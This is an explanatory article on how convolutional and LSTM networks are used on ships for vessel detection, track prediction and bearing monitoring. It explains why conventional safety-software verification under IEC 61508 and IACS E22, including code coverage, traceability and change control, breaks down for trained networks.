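# Verifying convolutional and LSTM neural networks in safety-critical ship systems

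## What convolutional and LSTM networks do on a ship

Convolutional networks and long short-term memory (LSTM) networks are artificial neural networks, computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples. On ships, convolutional networks mostly find vessels and obstacles in camera images. LSTM networks process sequences, such as a ship's successive position reports or vibration measurements from a bearing. Camera systems that recognise other ships are already on sale. Anyone relying on them for safety has to check them first, but the established checks for ship software are designed for programs that engineers wrote line by line.

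A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights hold what the network has learned, and even a small ship detector has about two million of them.

Training sets the weights. Developers collect inputs with the right answers, such as photographs in which people have drawn a box round every ship. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody writes a rule for what a ship looks like. A network can fit its training examples too closely and then fail on new ones, which is called overfitting.

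When training ends, the developers can freeze the model so that its weights no longer change in service. A frozen model is reproducible, so the same input from the same starting state gives the same output. *VerifAI* (Koch, Stach and colleagues), a German study of how to certify AI-based ship equipment, covers only frozen models, because a model that kept changing would make its certificate meaningless. *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (Murray, Rødseth and colleagues, 2022), from Norway, reaches much the same view and calls learning in service unrealistic for a safety-certified vehicle. A frozen model is still subject to drift, in which conditions change and performance can fall, for example because new ships look different from those in the training images.

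### What goes in and what comes out

A convolutional network takes in an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across the whole grid. Each filter is a set of learned weights, and at every position it produces one number, which is high where the patch of image matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge. These numbers form new grids, and the next layer slides its own filters over them, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated shapes. Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Deep Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicles in Marine Environments*, single out two features of the design: each neuron connects to only a few neurons in the layer before, and all positions share the same weights. A classifier outputs one label for the whole image, while a detector outputs a list of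 boxes, each with a position, a size, a class such as "cargo ship" and a score for how strongly the image supports it.

An LSTM network processes a sequence one step at a time. Its memory of earlier inputs is two sets of numbers, the hidden state and the cell state, which it combines with the new input and updates at each step. Learned weights control how much of the old memory stays and how much of the new input enters. Earlier recurrent networks also carried a memory forward, but they were hard to train on long sequences because the error signal fades as it passes back through many steps. The LSTM design reduces that problem. The output depends on earlier inputs as well as the latest one, and may be a single number, such as the remaining life of a machine part, or a new sequence, such as a ship's next ten positions.

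### Where ships use them

Object recognition is the most common use. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *HMPNet*, built a convolutional detector for images taken from a ship's viewpoint. They collected over 18,000 photographs, labelled 12 kinds of object, including cargo ships, buoys and lighthouses, and trained a network of two million weights on images of 640 by 640 pixels. It reached 80.9% mean average precision, a score that rises as a detector finds more of the objects and falls as it makes more false detections. For that score, a fairly loose fit between the network's box and the true one counted as correct. Averaged over stricter requirements for the fit, the score was 59.1%. In a scene at dusk, all four rival detectors missed objects that the new one found. The researchers chose that scene, so it shows that such detectors can miss objects at dusk but not how often they do.

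Track prediction mostly relies on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships report their identity, position, course and speed by radio. *WAY* (2025) describes an earlier design in which an LSTM encoder processes a ship's past positions and an LSTM decoder uses the result to predict a series of coordinates. *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (2026) cites work that also used LSTMs to reconstruct the paths vessels had taken. According to *Trustworthy Geospatial AI Workflows* (2026), researchers have applied LSTMs widely to AIS data, but forecast quality varies with the sea area, how far ahead the forecast extends and the condition of the AIS reports. Accuracy measured in one strait may therefore not hold in another.

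In collision avoidance support, a network usually supplies information to other software that proposes the manoeuvre. One example is an August 2026 partnership between SEA.AI, which makes camera recognition systems, and the bridge equipment maker Anschütz. MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite* (2026) reported that the companies plan to feed SEA.AI's recognition of vessels, buoys, debris and people in the water into a navigation suite that plans avoidance tracks under the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. Cameras help because radar can miss small or low targets and AIS shows only ships with a working transmitter. The integration was still at the design stage.

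Murray and colleagues think this division of labour is right. Recognising objects is a fairly constrained task, more so than choosing a manoeuvre. This is because the COLREGs mostly cover two ships at a time and rely on "good seamanship", and because the outcome of a manoeuvre depends on what the officer on the other ship decides.

Machinery monitoring is the fourth use. In *A Real-Time Diagnostic System Using a Long Short-Term Memory Model*, Shen, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two LSTM layers to estimate the remaining life of a propeller bearing from its vibration. They split each second of signal, which contains 25,600 measurements, into 400 segments. The network outputs a health index that starts at 100. Below 97 the bearing counts as worn, and below 60 the crew should stop the shaft and repair or replace the bearing. The researchers raised the second threshold from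 40 to leave more margin. When they increased the load on the bearing, the index began to drop sharply at minute 2,398 and was below 60 by minute 2,408, so a crew would have had about ten minutes' notice. They ran the tests on a laboratory rig with a two-horsepower motor and a propeller 12.4 centimetres across, and it is still unclear how well the method would work with the noise and changing loads of a ship at sea.

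Murray and colleagues write that a collision avoidance system must first detect every object that could cause a collision. It must then estimate the other ship's position, heading and speed, and predict its track. The failures that matter most for a collision are therefore missing a ship, placing it wrongly and failing to predict its turn, since the software may then plan a course straight through it. A false detection does less direct harm, although an unnecessary turn in crowded water can create a new conflict. A ship can run aground when a network misses the coast or a buoy that marks a shoal. A monitoring network that rates a failing bearing as healthy can also contribute to a grounding, though less directly. Michel, Mehanna and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive fault prediction in marine diesel engines using multivariate machine learning*, list compromised safety among the consequences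 of engine failure, and a ship that loses propulsion close to shore may drift aground.

### The VerifAI study

VerifAI was a project to work out how an authority could approve this kind of equipment. The Fraunhofer Center for Maritime Logistics and Services (CML), a research institute in Hamburg, carried it out with Germany's Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency (BSH), and the German transport ministry paid for it. The findings reflect research up to August 2022 and are Fraunhofer's own, not the official view of the BSH. However, two BSH staff members co-wrote the journal summary, also titled *VerifAI*, which Stach, Koch and colleagues published in September 2024.

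The researchers first surveyed the market, examining 18 products from 16 companies, from camera-based berthing aids to complete autonomous container ships. Seventeen of the products were for installation on board and one was for use on land. All of them used ordinary colour cameras and recognised objects in the images in some form. Some also predicted the behaviour of other ships. The researchers found no performance requirement for such cameras from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets the rules for international shipping, although radar, AIS and satellite positioning all have one. A standard for a sensor's data fixes in advance much of what can reach the network that processes it. Without such a standard for cameras, an auditor has to establish this for each product.

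Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their survey permits only a first estimate of how much AI a product contains, because they worked from the manufacturers' own product literature. The survey is also a few years old, and some of the products have changed since. The shipowner SFL is extending one of them, Orca AI, across 44 vessels, according to a company notice in The Maritime Executive, *SFL Expands Orca AI Deployment Following Successful Initial Rollout* (2026). Avikus, another company in the survey, is studying a bridge that the crew could leave unmanned on the open ocean under set low-risk conditions. Its partners include ABS, an American classification society (an organisation that sets technical rules for ships and certifies compliance). MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes this as a concept study, so no ship sails that way yet under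 the project.

VerifAI named three obstacles to certification. One is "generalization of the operational domain", which roughly means knowing that a system will work in all its intended conditions when its developers could train and test it on only a sample of them. The others are managing the quality of the data in design and validation, and "novel and complex model architectures".

A network's architecture is the kinds of layer it has and how they connect. Part of the obstacle is complexity. A person can follow a decision tree, a model made of if-then branches, from the question to the answer. A deep network consists of many layers of weighted sums, and an auditor who reads them learns very little about why the network reported a ship. Novelty is a separate difficulty. Manufacturers already use many architectures and nobody can predict the next ones, so an authority that wrote a procedure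 for each could never keep up. In the journal version, Stach and colleagues changed the wording to an "increasing variety" of architectures, which emphasizes this second difficulty. Koch and colleagues concluded that architecture-specific checks are impractical and proposed judging every system by its inputs and outputs alone. This keeps the work manageable but gives up any evidence that the inside of a particular network could provide.

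Developments since 2022 support the worry about variety. In *AI for Maritime Security* (2026), Gocer, Bhuiyan and colleagues compared five convolutional networks with a vision transformer, which relates all parts of an image to one another instead of sliding small filters over it. The transformer did best, with 100% accuracy, but the whole dataset had only 6,468 images, so the result doesn't show how well the model would work at sea. For track prediction, *AIS-Based Vessel Trajectory Prediction Using Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2026) reports substantial gains from networks that retrieve relevant information from an external memory. *AIS Data-Driven Maritime Monitoring Based on Transformer* (2025), a review, lists several predictors that still use an LSTM or a convolutional network, combined with a transformer. A method for checking either of these older types could still be useful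 for part of such a hybrid.

### A bearing sensor and a track predictor

To show how their proposal would work, Koch and colleagues invented a product: a camera that finds ships and displays their bearing, that is, their direction as seen from the ship carrying it. Bearings matter because the COLREGs treat an approaching vessel whose compass bearing hardly changes as a collision risk. The fictitious data sheet gives these figures:

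| Property | Bearing sensor |
|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, on the foreship mast, facing forward |
| Image | 2592 × 1944 pixels, 15 frames a second |
| Lens | 10 mm focal length, 122° field of view |
| Light and weather | Daylight; clear visibility, with no rain, fog, spray or dust |
| Ship motion | Roll up to 5°, pitch up to 3° |
| Ships to recognise | Cargo ships only |
| Promised performance | Recognises 95% of ships; under 5% false detections of other objects |
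| Output | Camera picture with bearings marked; data stream for other bridge equipment |

The study splits the sensor into a module that draws boxes around ships and another that converts the boxes into bearings. It does not specify the type of network for the first module. A convolutional network is the usual choice, and the example assumes one. The network then receives about 15 million numbers per frame, very few of which represent a distant ship. With this kind of lens, a 200-metre cargo ship lying broadside five nautical miles dead ahead would be about 16 pixels long.

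The second component of the running example is a frozen LSTM that predicts where another ship will go. It is purely illustrative and has no counterpart in VerifAI. Suppose its input is a 60-step sequence of that ship's AIS reports, one every ten seconds for ten minutes, each with latitude, longitude, speed and course. After the last report, it outputs the ship's expected position for each of the next ten minutes. Collision avoidance software uses those positions to judge whether the two ships will pass clear of each other.

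Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. For the bearing sensor, an auditor would check, among other things, whether it recognises 95% of cargo ships in daylight and clear visibility. Validation means checking that the requirements and the system fit the real use. The sensor could pass verification and still fail validation, because a bridge crew also has to avoid fishing boats and yachts, which the data sheet leaves out.

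The third term is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions within which a component is meant to work. VerifAI took the idea from the car industry. For the sensor, the rows on light, weather, ship motion and ship type define most of the ODD, and Koch and colleagues want a component to give no output outside its domain. Some of these limits, such as a roll of 5 degrees, are easy to apply because an instrument can measure them, but "clear visibility" would need a number before anyone could test against it. The track predictor also needs an ODD, which would have to cover the sequence of AIS reports as well as the permitted values in a single report. For example, it would have to state how long a gap between reports the network must tolerate and what kinds of manoeuvre the preceding ten minutes may contain.

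## How conventional ship software is verified and why the method fails on a trained network

Engineers verify conventional safety software in steps, checking the result of each step against the one before. They identify what could go wrong, specify what the software must do about it, design and code the software, and test it against the specification. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in any industry, sets out a widely used version of this process. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) shows how the standard applies to a whole vessel.

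Conventional verification starts with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm. Engineers use the results to assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The greater the risk, the higher the level and the more evidence the developers must produce.

The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for developers and assessors, sets out that evidence. Developers write the safety requirements before the detailed design. They divide the software into modules and specify tests for each. Code review is mandatory at every level, and the reviewer must find the code readable, understandable and testable. Integration tests check that the modules work together and with the hardware, and developers document the expected result of each test case. At SIL 1 an independent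 person can assess the software, but at SIL 4 the guide highly recommends an independent organisation.

Testers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests have exercised. The guide's demands grow with the level:

| Level | What the module tests must cover |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Every entry point, where other code can call the module |
| SIL 2 | Also every statement |
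| SIL 3 | Also every branch, so both outcomes of each decision |
| SIL 4 | Also every condition within a decision (100% MC/DC) |

MC/DC stands for modified condition/decision coverage. NASA requires it for its own safety-critical code and lists aircraft and car standards that do the same.

### What classification societies ask for

Classification societies share a common rule, Unified Requirement E22, which the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) published as *Computer-based systems* (2023). It lists IEC 61508 for information only, so the societies do not impose that standard on ships. Revision 3 of E22 applies to ships contracted for construction since 1 July 2024, and individual societies have copied it into their own rules, as in the Polish Register of Shipping's *Computer Based Systems* (2024). Revision 3 still appears to be current, since the Russian Maritime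 Register of Shipping's *Requirements of IMO and IACS which enter into force*, which covers changes from July 2026 onwards, includes no newer revision.

E22 sorts systems by what happens when they fail. Failure of a Category III system, such as steering control, could be immediately dangerous. Failure of a Category II system could eventually become dangerous, and failure of a Category I system should not lead to danger. Societies do not normally verify Category I systems. The category depends on the use as well as the technology. IACS gives diagnostics systems as an example of Category I and alarm systems for propulsion machinery as an example of Category II. A network that estimates bearing wear could therefore go unverified if it only advises the maintenance crew, but need full approval if it drives an alarm.

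For Categories II and III, the supplier submits a description of the system for approval and tests the software. A surveyor from the society then witnesses a factory acceptance test, another test after installation, and a test of all the ship's integrated systems together. Before any later change, somebody must analyse what it could affect. After the change, regression tests check that nothing else has got worse, and it must be possible to go back to the previous version.

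E22 excludes equipment that other regulations already cover, such as the navigation systems required by SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea. E22 therefore doesn't apply to a compulsory radar, but it is less clear whether it applies to a voluntary camera aid like the bearing sensor.

### An alarm with three conditions

The requirement for a collision alarm, for example, can be written in one sentence: the alarm sounds if another ship's closest approach will be under 1 nautical mile, the time until then is under 12 minutes, and the officer has not yet acknowledged the target. In code, this is one decision with three conditions joined by AND.

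MC/DC asks the tester to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests do this:

| Test | Closest approach | Time to it | Acknowledged? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 miles | 8 minutes | No | Alarm |
| 2 | 2 miles | 8 minutes | No | No alarm |
| 3 | 0.5 miles | 20 minutes | No | No alarm |
| 4 | 0.5 miles | 8 minutes | Yes | No alarm |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in distance, so if the result changes, distance must have caused it. Comparing test 1 with tests 3 and 4 does the same for time and acknowledgement. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough to show the effect of each condition. A longer chain of ANDs always needs one more test than it has conditions.

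Suppose the programmer typed OR instead of AND between the first two conditions. Tests 1 and 4 alone would exercise both branches, but the faulty program would pass both tests. In test 2, the program would sound an alarm for a ship that will pass two miles away, and the tester would find the mistake.

MC/DC can miss a wrong limit. If the programmer typed 0.9 miles instead of 1, all four tests would still pass, so testers add cases on either side of each limit, here 0.99 and 1.00 miles. They know where to put these cases because the requirement states the limit.

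A few tests can represent millions of possible encounters because testers assume that inputs that follow the same path through the code behave alike. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) calls this assumption homogeneity. If the alarm works at 0.5 miles and 8 minutes, testers have no reason to expect it to fail at 0.6 miles and 7 minutes.

### The same measure on a network

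The code that runs a trained network is short. It consists of a few loops that compute weighted sums and, in many designs, one decision with a single condition, which checks whether the sum is below zero. One photograph will normally make this condition both true and false thousands of times, so it achieves full statement, branch and MC/DC coverage for this part of the program.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that, for most of the networks tested, one randomly chosen input exercised 100% of the code, while fewer than 10% of the neurons produced an output above the chosen threshold. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) likewise says that code coverage is seldom a demanding test for such systems, because their decision logic comes from training data. The program computes practically every neuron for every input, as *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for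 Testing Neural Networks* (2022) points out, and its behaviour varies only with the neurons' values.

If all the weights of a ship detector were replaced with random numbers, the detector would be useless, but its code would be the same and one photograph would still cover all of it. Code coverage therefore provides almost no evidence of whether the network recognises ships. A network can reach the coverage for SIL 4, the most demanding level, with almost no testing. Researchers have since adapted MC/DC to neurons, but that measure differs from the one in the standard.

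The method still works for the ordinary code around the network. For example, the sensor's second module uses plain geometry to convert a box's position into a bearing. For an undistorted lens with a 122° view across 2592 pixels, a box centred 718 pixels to the right of the middle is 45° off the camera's axis. A tester can calculate the correct angle for any other position in the same way.

### Where each link breaks

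Most of the hazard analysis still applies to a trained network, because missing a ship is dangerous whether a programmer wrote the recognition rule or a network learned it. Barker and colleagues keep this part of IEC 61508 and change only the later steps, following ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. The exception is the fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to specific causes, such as a broken cable. Jungbauer, an engineer at the naval electronics company TKMS ATLAS ELEKTRONIK, notes that nobody can define those causes for a deep network, so the branch stops at a general "AI error".

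Written requirements are a much bigger problem. The alarm's requirement determines the correct output for every possible input, and nobody has written one that does this for "cargo ship". A description such as "a large hull with a superstructure near the stern" describes a ship rather than an arrangement of pixel values, and it fails when the ship is seen from straight ahead or is half hidden behind another. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that no one can list all the images that a camera reading road signs might capture. Developers use trained networks largely because they cannot write the rule themselves.

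The bearing sensor does have one clear requirement, to recognise 95% of ships. But this is an average over many images and doesn't specify which ships the sensor may miss. If ships seen bow-on, which include those heading straight for the camera, made up only 4% of the test images, a sensor that missed all of them could still pass.

Traceability means being able to follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. In the alarm, the "1 nautical mile" requirement can be traced to one line of code and to the tests at 0.99 and 1.00. A network has no single weight for "cargo ships only", because training adjusted all the weights together and the network meets any requirement through all of them jointly. In ordinary software, an auditor can also trace backwards from the code and question any line that matches no requirement. This check doesn't work on a network's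 two million weights, because no individual weight matches a requirement.

Code review fails for a similar reason. A reviewer can confirm that the loops multiply and add correctly, but everything that distinguishes a good detector from a bad one is in a long file of decimal numbers, which the reviewer can't judge by reading. Module tests don't help much either, because they need an expected output for each module. Nobody knows what the fourth layer of a network should produce for a given photograph, so testers can judge only the final answer.

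Checking even the final answer requires a test oracle, which is a way to determine the correct output. For the alarm, the oracle is the written requirement. For a photograph, it is usually a person who draws the boxes. Pei and colleagues describe the cost of this labelling as prohibitive and add that even experts often struggle to label a large set of complicated inputs efficiently. The bearing sensor produces 54,000 images an hour at 15 frames a second. Some show a distant ship so small that the person labelling it may not be sure what it is.

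The track predictor has a better oracle, at least for recorded traffic. A tester can run the network on ten minutes of old AIS reports and compare its predictions with where the ship went next. However, the same ten minutes could have led to more than one reasonable track, so a large error does not always mean a poor prediction. The tester also has no recorded track to compare against when the encounter is invented.

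Pei and colleagues avoid the work of labelling inputs by giving the same input to several networks built for the same task. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong. This method cannot find a mistake that all the networks share, and they may well share mistakes if their developers trained them on similar pictures.

Nothing formally prevents a network from passing acceptance tests, but a pass proves less than it does for conventional software. E22's minimum for software testing is black-box testing, in which the tester supplies inputs and observes outputs without looking inside. Koch and colleagues proposed much the same for AI systems in VerifAI. According to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, however, homogeneity does not hold for networks, because a tiny change to an input can change the answer. Pei and colleagues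 found that a network that steers a car correctly turned left on one road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. A successful test in bright daylight may therefore be weak evidence that a network will handle the same scene correctly under a cloud.

IEC 61508 gives black-box testing limited weight. An informal scale in one of its annexes, which the 61508 Association reproduces, ranks black-box testing based on judgement lowest, tests with a coverage measure in the middle, and formal proof highest. Under the annex, the lowest rank is enough for SIL 1 and 2, but SIL 3 calls for the middle rank where it is available. Behavioural tests alone would therefore give a network a plausible case only at SIL 1 and 2.

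The last step is change control. If the owner wants the alarm to sound at 15 minutes instead of 12, an engineer can say that the change will affect only encounters between 12 and 15 minutes away. But suppose the bearing sensor often mistakes fishing boats for cargo ships, and the developers retrain it with more pictures of fishing boats. Retraining can change any of the weights, most of which also help to recognise cargo ships. In the impact analysis that E22 requires, the developers can then only conclude that everything may have changed, so they have to repeat all the tests. Restoring the old version is easy, though, because they only need the old weights file.

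### Are networks non-deterministic?

Non-determinism mostly does not explain these failures in a frozen model, since the calculation involves no chance. It is a fair objection to a system that goes on learning in service. People in the field often give this simpler explanation, saying that a neural network can produce different outputs from the same input, while the standards are written for repeatable software. Barker and colleagues list non-deterministic behaviour among the challenges that IEC 61508 does not fully address, and Jungbauer describes the approval problem in similar terms.

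Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives the example of a computer that keeps one significant digit. It calculates 7 + 4 as 10, and subtracting 5 leaves 5. If it first calculates 4 − 5 and then adds 7, it gets 6. Real processors keep far more digits, but they add numbers in different orders, so the last digits of their results can differ.

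The researchers ran fixed convolutional networks on 75 combinations of hardware and got up to 26 different outputs for the same input. On ordinary processors, each machine always repeated its result, but on graphics processors, 39 of 99 outputs varied from run to run. This was mainly because the software timed several ways of doing the calculation at start-up and picked whichever was fastest at that moment. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports a similar case on AMD hardware, where 10,000 identical runs of one operation gave three different results.

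These differences are usually far too small to matter. Schlögl and colleagues give an example where two processors labelled a picture "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011, while a third computed 0.49999996 and labelled it "coat". The label changed only because the score was almost exactly at the threshold, and they found such changes to be rare.

Developers can also remove much of the variation. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small convolutional network on four models of Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. When all four boards used the same type of calculation software, their 1,000 outputs were identical to the last bit. Switching to different calculation software on one board changed every output slightly but changed no label. These differences disappeared when they converted the network to 8-bit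 whole numbers, which avoid the rounding problem. The result may not hold on every ship's computer, because some Intel-type processors handle 8-bit calculations in a way that can bring the differences back.

A supplier should therefore test the network on the hardware and software that will go on board. E22 already generally requires this for the factory test. The 61508 Association's guide treats any change in compiler optimisation as a significant modification, and the same rule could apply to a change of calculation software. Both sets of repeated measurements on whole networks used convolutional networks. An LSTM carries rounding differences from each step into the next, so the developers of the track predictor would have to measure separately how much those differences grow over 60 steps.

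Repeatable results can also be wrong. The network on the Raspberry Pi boards had a test accuracy of only 63.4%, and it made the same mistakes on every board that used the same calculation software. If the bearing sensor misses a ship in a particular frame, it will almost always miss it again when that frame is replayed. It may find the ship in the next frame, after a slight roll has changed the pixels. This is closer to a design fault that appears whenever the right conditions return, although it looks like chance from the bridge. A second identical sensor working from the same picture would offer hardly any protection.

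The main problems are that nobody has a complete statement of what the network should do, or a reliable way to predict its output for a new image. Making every calculation repeatable would not solve either problem.

### Putting part of the specification into the data

AMLAS, a method from Paterson and colleagues, partly addresses the missing specification. Developers treat the data as an encoding of the specification and write requirements for the data, as they would for code. The requirements cover both the training and the test images.

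For the bearing sensor, such a requirement might specify 500 images of cargo ships in every combination of 12 viewing angles, five distances and three levels of daylight. An auditor could check this by counting. It would also restore some traceability, since the hazard "misses a ship seen bow-on" could be traced to a particular group of images. That group would have its own pass mark, so a total failure on bow-on ships would be visible even if the average result was good. But the number of images needed rises quickly. This example has 180 combinations and needs 90,000 images, about five times as many as Zhang and colleagues collected for their whole detector.

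The data also give the right answer only for the images they contain, and they do not determine which features the network uses to reach it. Jungbauer's example is a network that may recognise a ship by the texture of the water instead of by its hull. If every cargo ship in the 90,000 images were under way with a bow wave, the collection could meet all its written requirements and the sensor might still miss a ship at anchor.

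## What makes convolutional networks hard to verify

A ship detector reduces millions of pixel values to a few boxes in a fixed series of steps. Most steps are simple arithmetic that an engineer can specify and check. The learned weights are much harder to check because they can affect the detector's output on new pictures in so many ways.

The table shows how much data one frame from the bearing sensor would produce at each stage. Every row after the first assumes a small detector of a common type with an input of 640 by 640 pixels. *WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used the same input size for the ten convolutional detectors it compared.

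| Stage | Size | Numbers or boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera frame | 2592 × 1944 pixels, 3 colours | 15,116,544 numbers |
| Resized frame | 640 × 640 pixels, 3 colours | 1,228,800 numbers |
| First convolution and ReLU | 640 × 640 positions, 32 filters | 13,107,200 numbers |
| Pooling | 320 × 320 positions, 32 filters | 3,276,800 numbers |
| Candidate boxes | Grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 | 8,400 boxes |
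| Threshold and overlap removal | | Usually a few boxes |

### From pixels to features

The program first shrinks the frame about fourfold in each direction. The 200-metre cargo ship five nautical miles away shrinks from 16 pixels long to four. If it stands 30 metres above the water, its height falls from about two pixels to less than one. A test or proof that starts from the resized picture cannot detect this loss, so an auditor has to test the resizing and the network together. Developers could instead cut the full frame into 640-pixel tiles, but that would take 20 tiles and about 20 times the computation.

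The first layer then slides its filters over the picture. At each position, a filter multiplies the 27 numbers beneath it (three by three pixels in three colours) by 27 weights and adds a constant called the bias:

y(i, j) = b + Σ w(c, u, v) · x(c, i + u, j + v)

Here x is the picture, w the weights, b the bias, c the colour, and i and j the position. The sum covers all three colours, and u and v each run from −1 to 1. A border of zeros, called padding, lets the filter work at the edge of the picture. The next function, ReLU, replaces negative y with zero and leaves positive y unchanged. A neuron is "on" if its output is positive and "off" if zero.

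For example, a filter for a single colour might have weights of 1, 0 and −1 in each of its three rows and a bias of −100. Where bright sky (200) on the left meets a dark hull (50) on the right, each row contributes 200 − 50 = 150, so y is 3 × 150 − 100 = 350 and the neuron is on. On even water, each row contributes 0, so y is −100 and the neuron is off.

A reviewer can check this filter by hand because it was designed to detect one kind of edge. Training rarely produces weights this simple, and in later layers each neuron adds up the outputs of many earlier filters.

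All positions in the image share the same weights, so 896 learned numbers (32 filters with 27 weights and a bias each) produce all 13.1 million outputs of the first layer. If a filter wrongly responds to a wave crest as it does to the edge of a hull, it will do so at all 409,600 positions and in every frame. Sharing weights also helps the tester a little, since a mistake found on the left of the image will probably occur on the right.

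Pooling keeps the largest number in each two-by-two block and discards the other three. Some detectors instead use a convolution that skips every second position. Either way, many different pictures can produce the same output, so an auditor can't work backwards from an output to a single cause. Pooling also widens the area that each later neuron depends on. After two three-by-three convolutions, that area is five by five pixels. Deep in the network, it can cover a whole ship and the water around it, so the network can learn from the water as well as the ship.

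### From features to boxes

The last layers divide the image into grids and output a box and a score for each cell. A cell in the finest grid covers eight by eight pixels, so the distant cargo ship spans only half the width of a cell.

The program drops every box whose score is below a threshold. Liang and colleagues used default thresholds from 0.25 to 0.40 when they drew the results of their convolutional detectors. This step is as easy to test as the limits in the collision alarm. However, the threshold comes from tuning rather than from a requirement. A lower threshold finds more ships but also produces more false detections, and the bearing sensor's data sheet includes a guarantee about each. Only measurements on images can establish whether any threshold meets both guarantees.

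Several boxes usually surround the same ship, so the program keeps the one with the highest score and deletes any that overlap it too much. It measures overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. This rule can delete a real ship. Suppose two ships fill boxes of equal height, each 100 pixels wide, and one box is 25 pixels to the right of the other. They share 75 pixels of width out of 125, an overlap of 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, the program would delete one box, and the crew would see one bearing instead of two. Liang and colleagues note that the choice of limit can hurt performance in densely packed scenes. The rule also complicates proof, because even if a box is guaranteed a minimum score, the program may delete it when a neighbouring box scores higher.

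### Why on/off patterns are not program branches

A three-by-three filter fits into a five-by-five patch in nine positions. Each of the nine outputs is on or off after ReLU, so there are at most 2⁹ = 512 on/off patterns. The edge filter above can produce all of them. A filter with only positive weights and a positive bias can produce just one, because pixel values are never negative, so all nine outputs are always on.

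These patterns resemble the paths through a program. Once the collision alarm's three conditions are settled, the program always does the same thing. Similarly, once the pattern fixes which neurons are on and which input each pooling step selects, the network's scores are weighted sums of the pixels. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes ReLU networks this way, as patchworks of linear formulas. The resemblance is looser for detectors that replace ReLU with a smooth function, as several in the YOLO family do, because their neurons don't switch sharply between on and off.

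Convolutional networks are hard to verify because they have so many possible activation patterns. According to *A Tropical Approach to Neural Networks with Piecewise Linear Activations* (2018), a layer with m ReLU outputs has at most 2^m patterns. For the first layer of the ship detector, that number has almost four million digits. Many of these patterns can never occur, because a 640 by 640 colour picture holds only 9.8 million bits, so there are fewer possible pictures than patterns. But the number of possible pictures still has almost three million digits.

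*Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) calls a full enumeration of a network's linear regions prohibitive and estimates their number by sampling. A more encouraging finding, cited in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020), is that the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. A tester might therefore be able to follow one picture through these regions as it gradually brightens, but brightening is only one of the 1.2 million directions in which the resized frame can vary.

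The patterns also lack meaning, because a neuron being on shows only that one weighted sum was above zero. By contrast, a person wrote the condition "the officer has acknowledged the target", and it has a known correct consequence. The next frame will almost certainly produce a slightly different pattern, and nobody can say what the network should do for each one. Coverage measures for networks therefore count neurons or groups of neurons instead of whole patterns.

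In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) try to make testing manageable for cameras that detect obstacles ahead of freight trains. They use the network's internal structure to sort possible images into classes, then run statistical tests to estimate the probability of a remaining error and set an upper limit on it at a stated confidence level. They consider this internal information essential for arguing that the tests have covered the network, which conflicts with Koch and colleagues' proposal to judge systems by their inputs and outputs alone. Peleska and colleagues' method does not require anyone to understand the network's processing, but it requires access to the weights, which manufacturers may not want to give.

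### Learning from the wake

Training strengthens any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not it belongs to the ship. Most moving ships leave a wake, which can be longer and easier to see than the hull.

*Hull First, Wake Second* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ship detectors depend on wakes. The researchers collected about 10,000 images from three public datasets and labelled each vessel as having a clear wake, a weak or absent wake, or an ambiguous one. YOLO11-m, a common convolutional detector, had an average precision of 57.3% overall but only 45.5% on vessels with little or no wake. It also produced 109 false detections on water that merely looked like a wake. When the researchers weakened the wake evidence, the detector's confidence in real vessels fell by an average of 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 1.

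Ships without wakes may also be harder to detect for other reasons, such as lying in crowded anchorages, so the 12-point gap probably overstates the wake's effect. The fall in confidence is better evidence because the vessel stays the same. Many of the images are aerial, and wakes are much more prominent from the air than from a ship's mast. However, one of the three sources contains views from shore and ships, and the researchers' remedy helped about as much there as on the aerial images.

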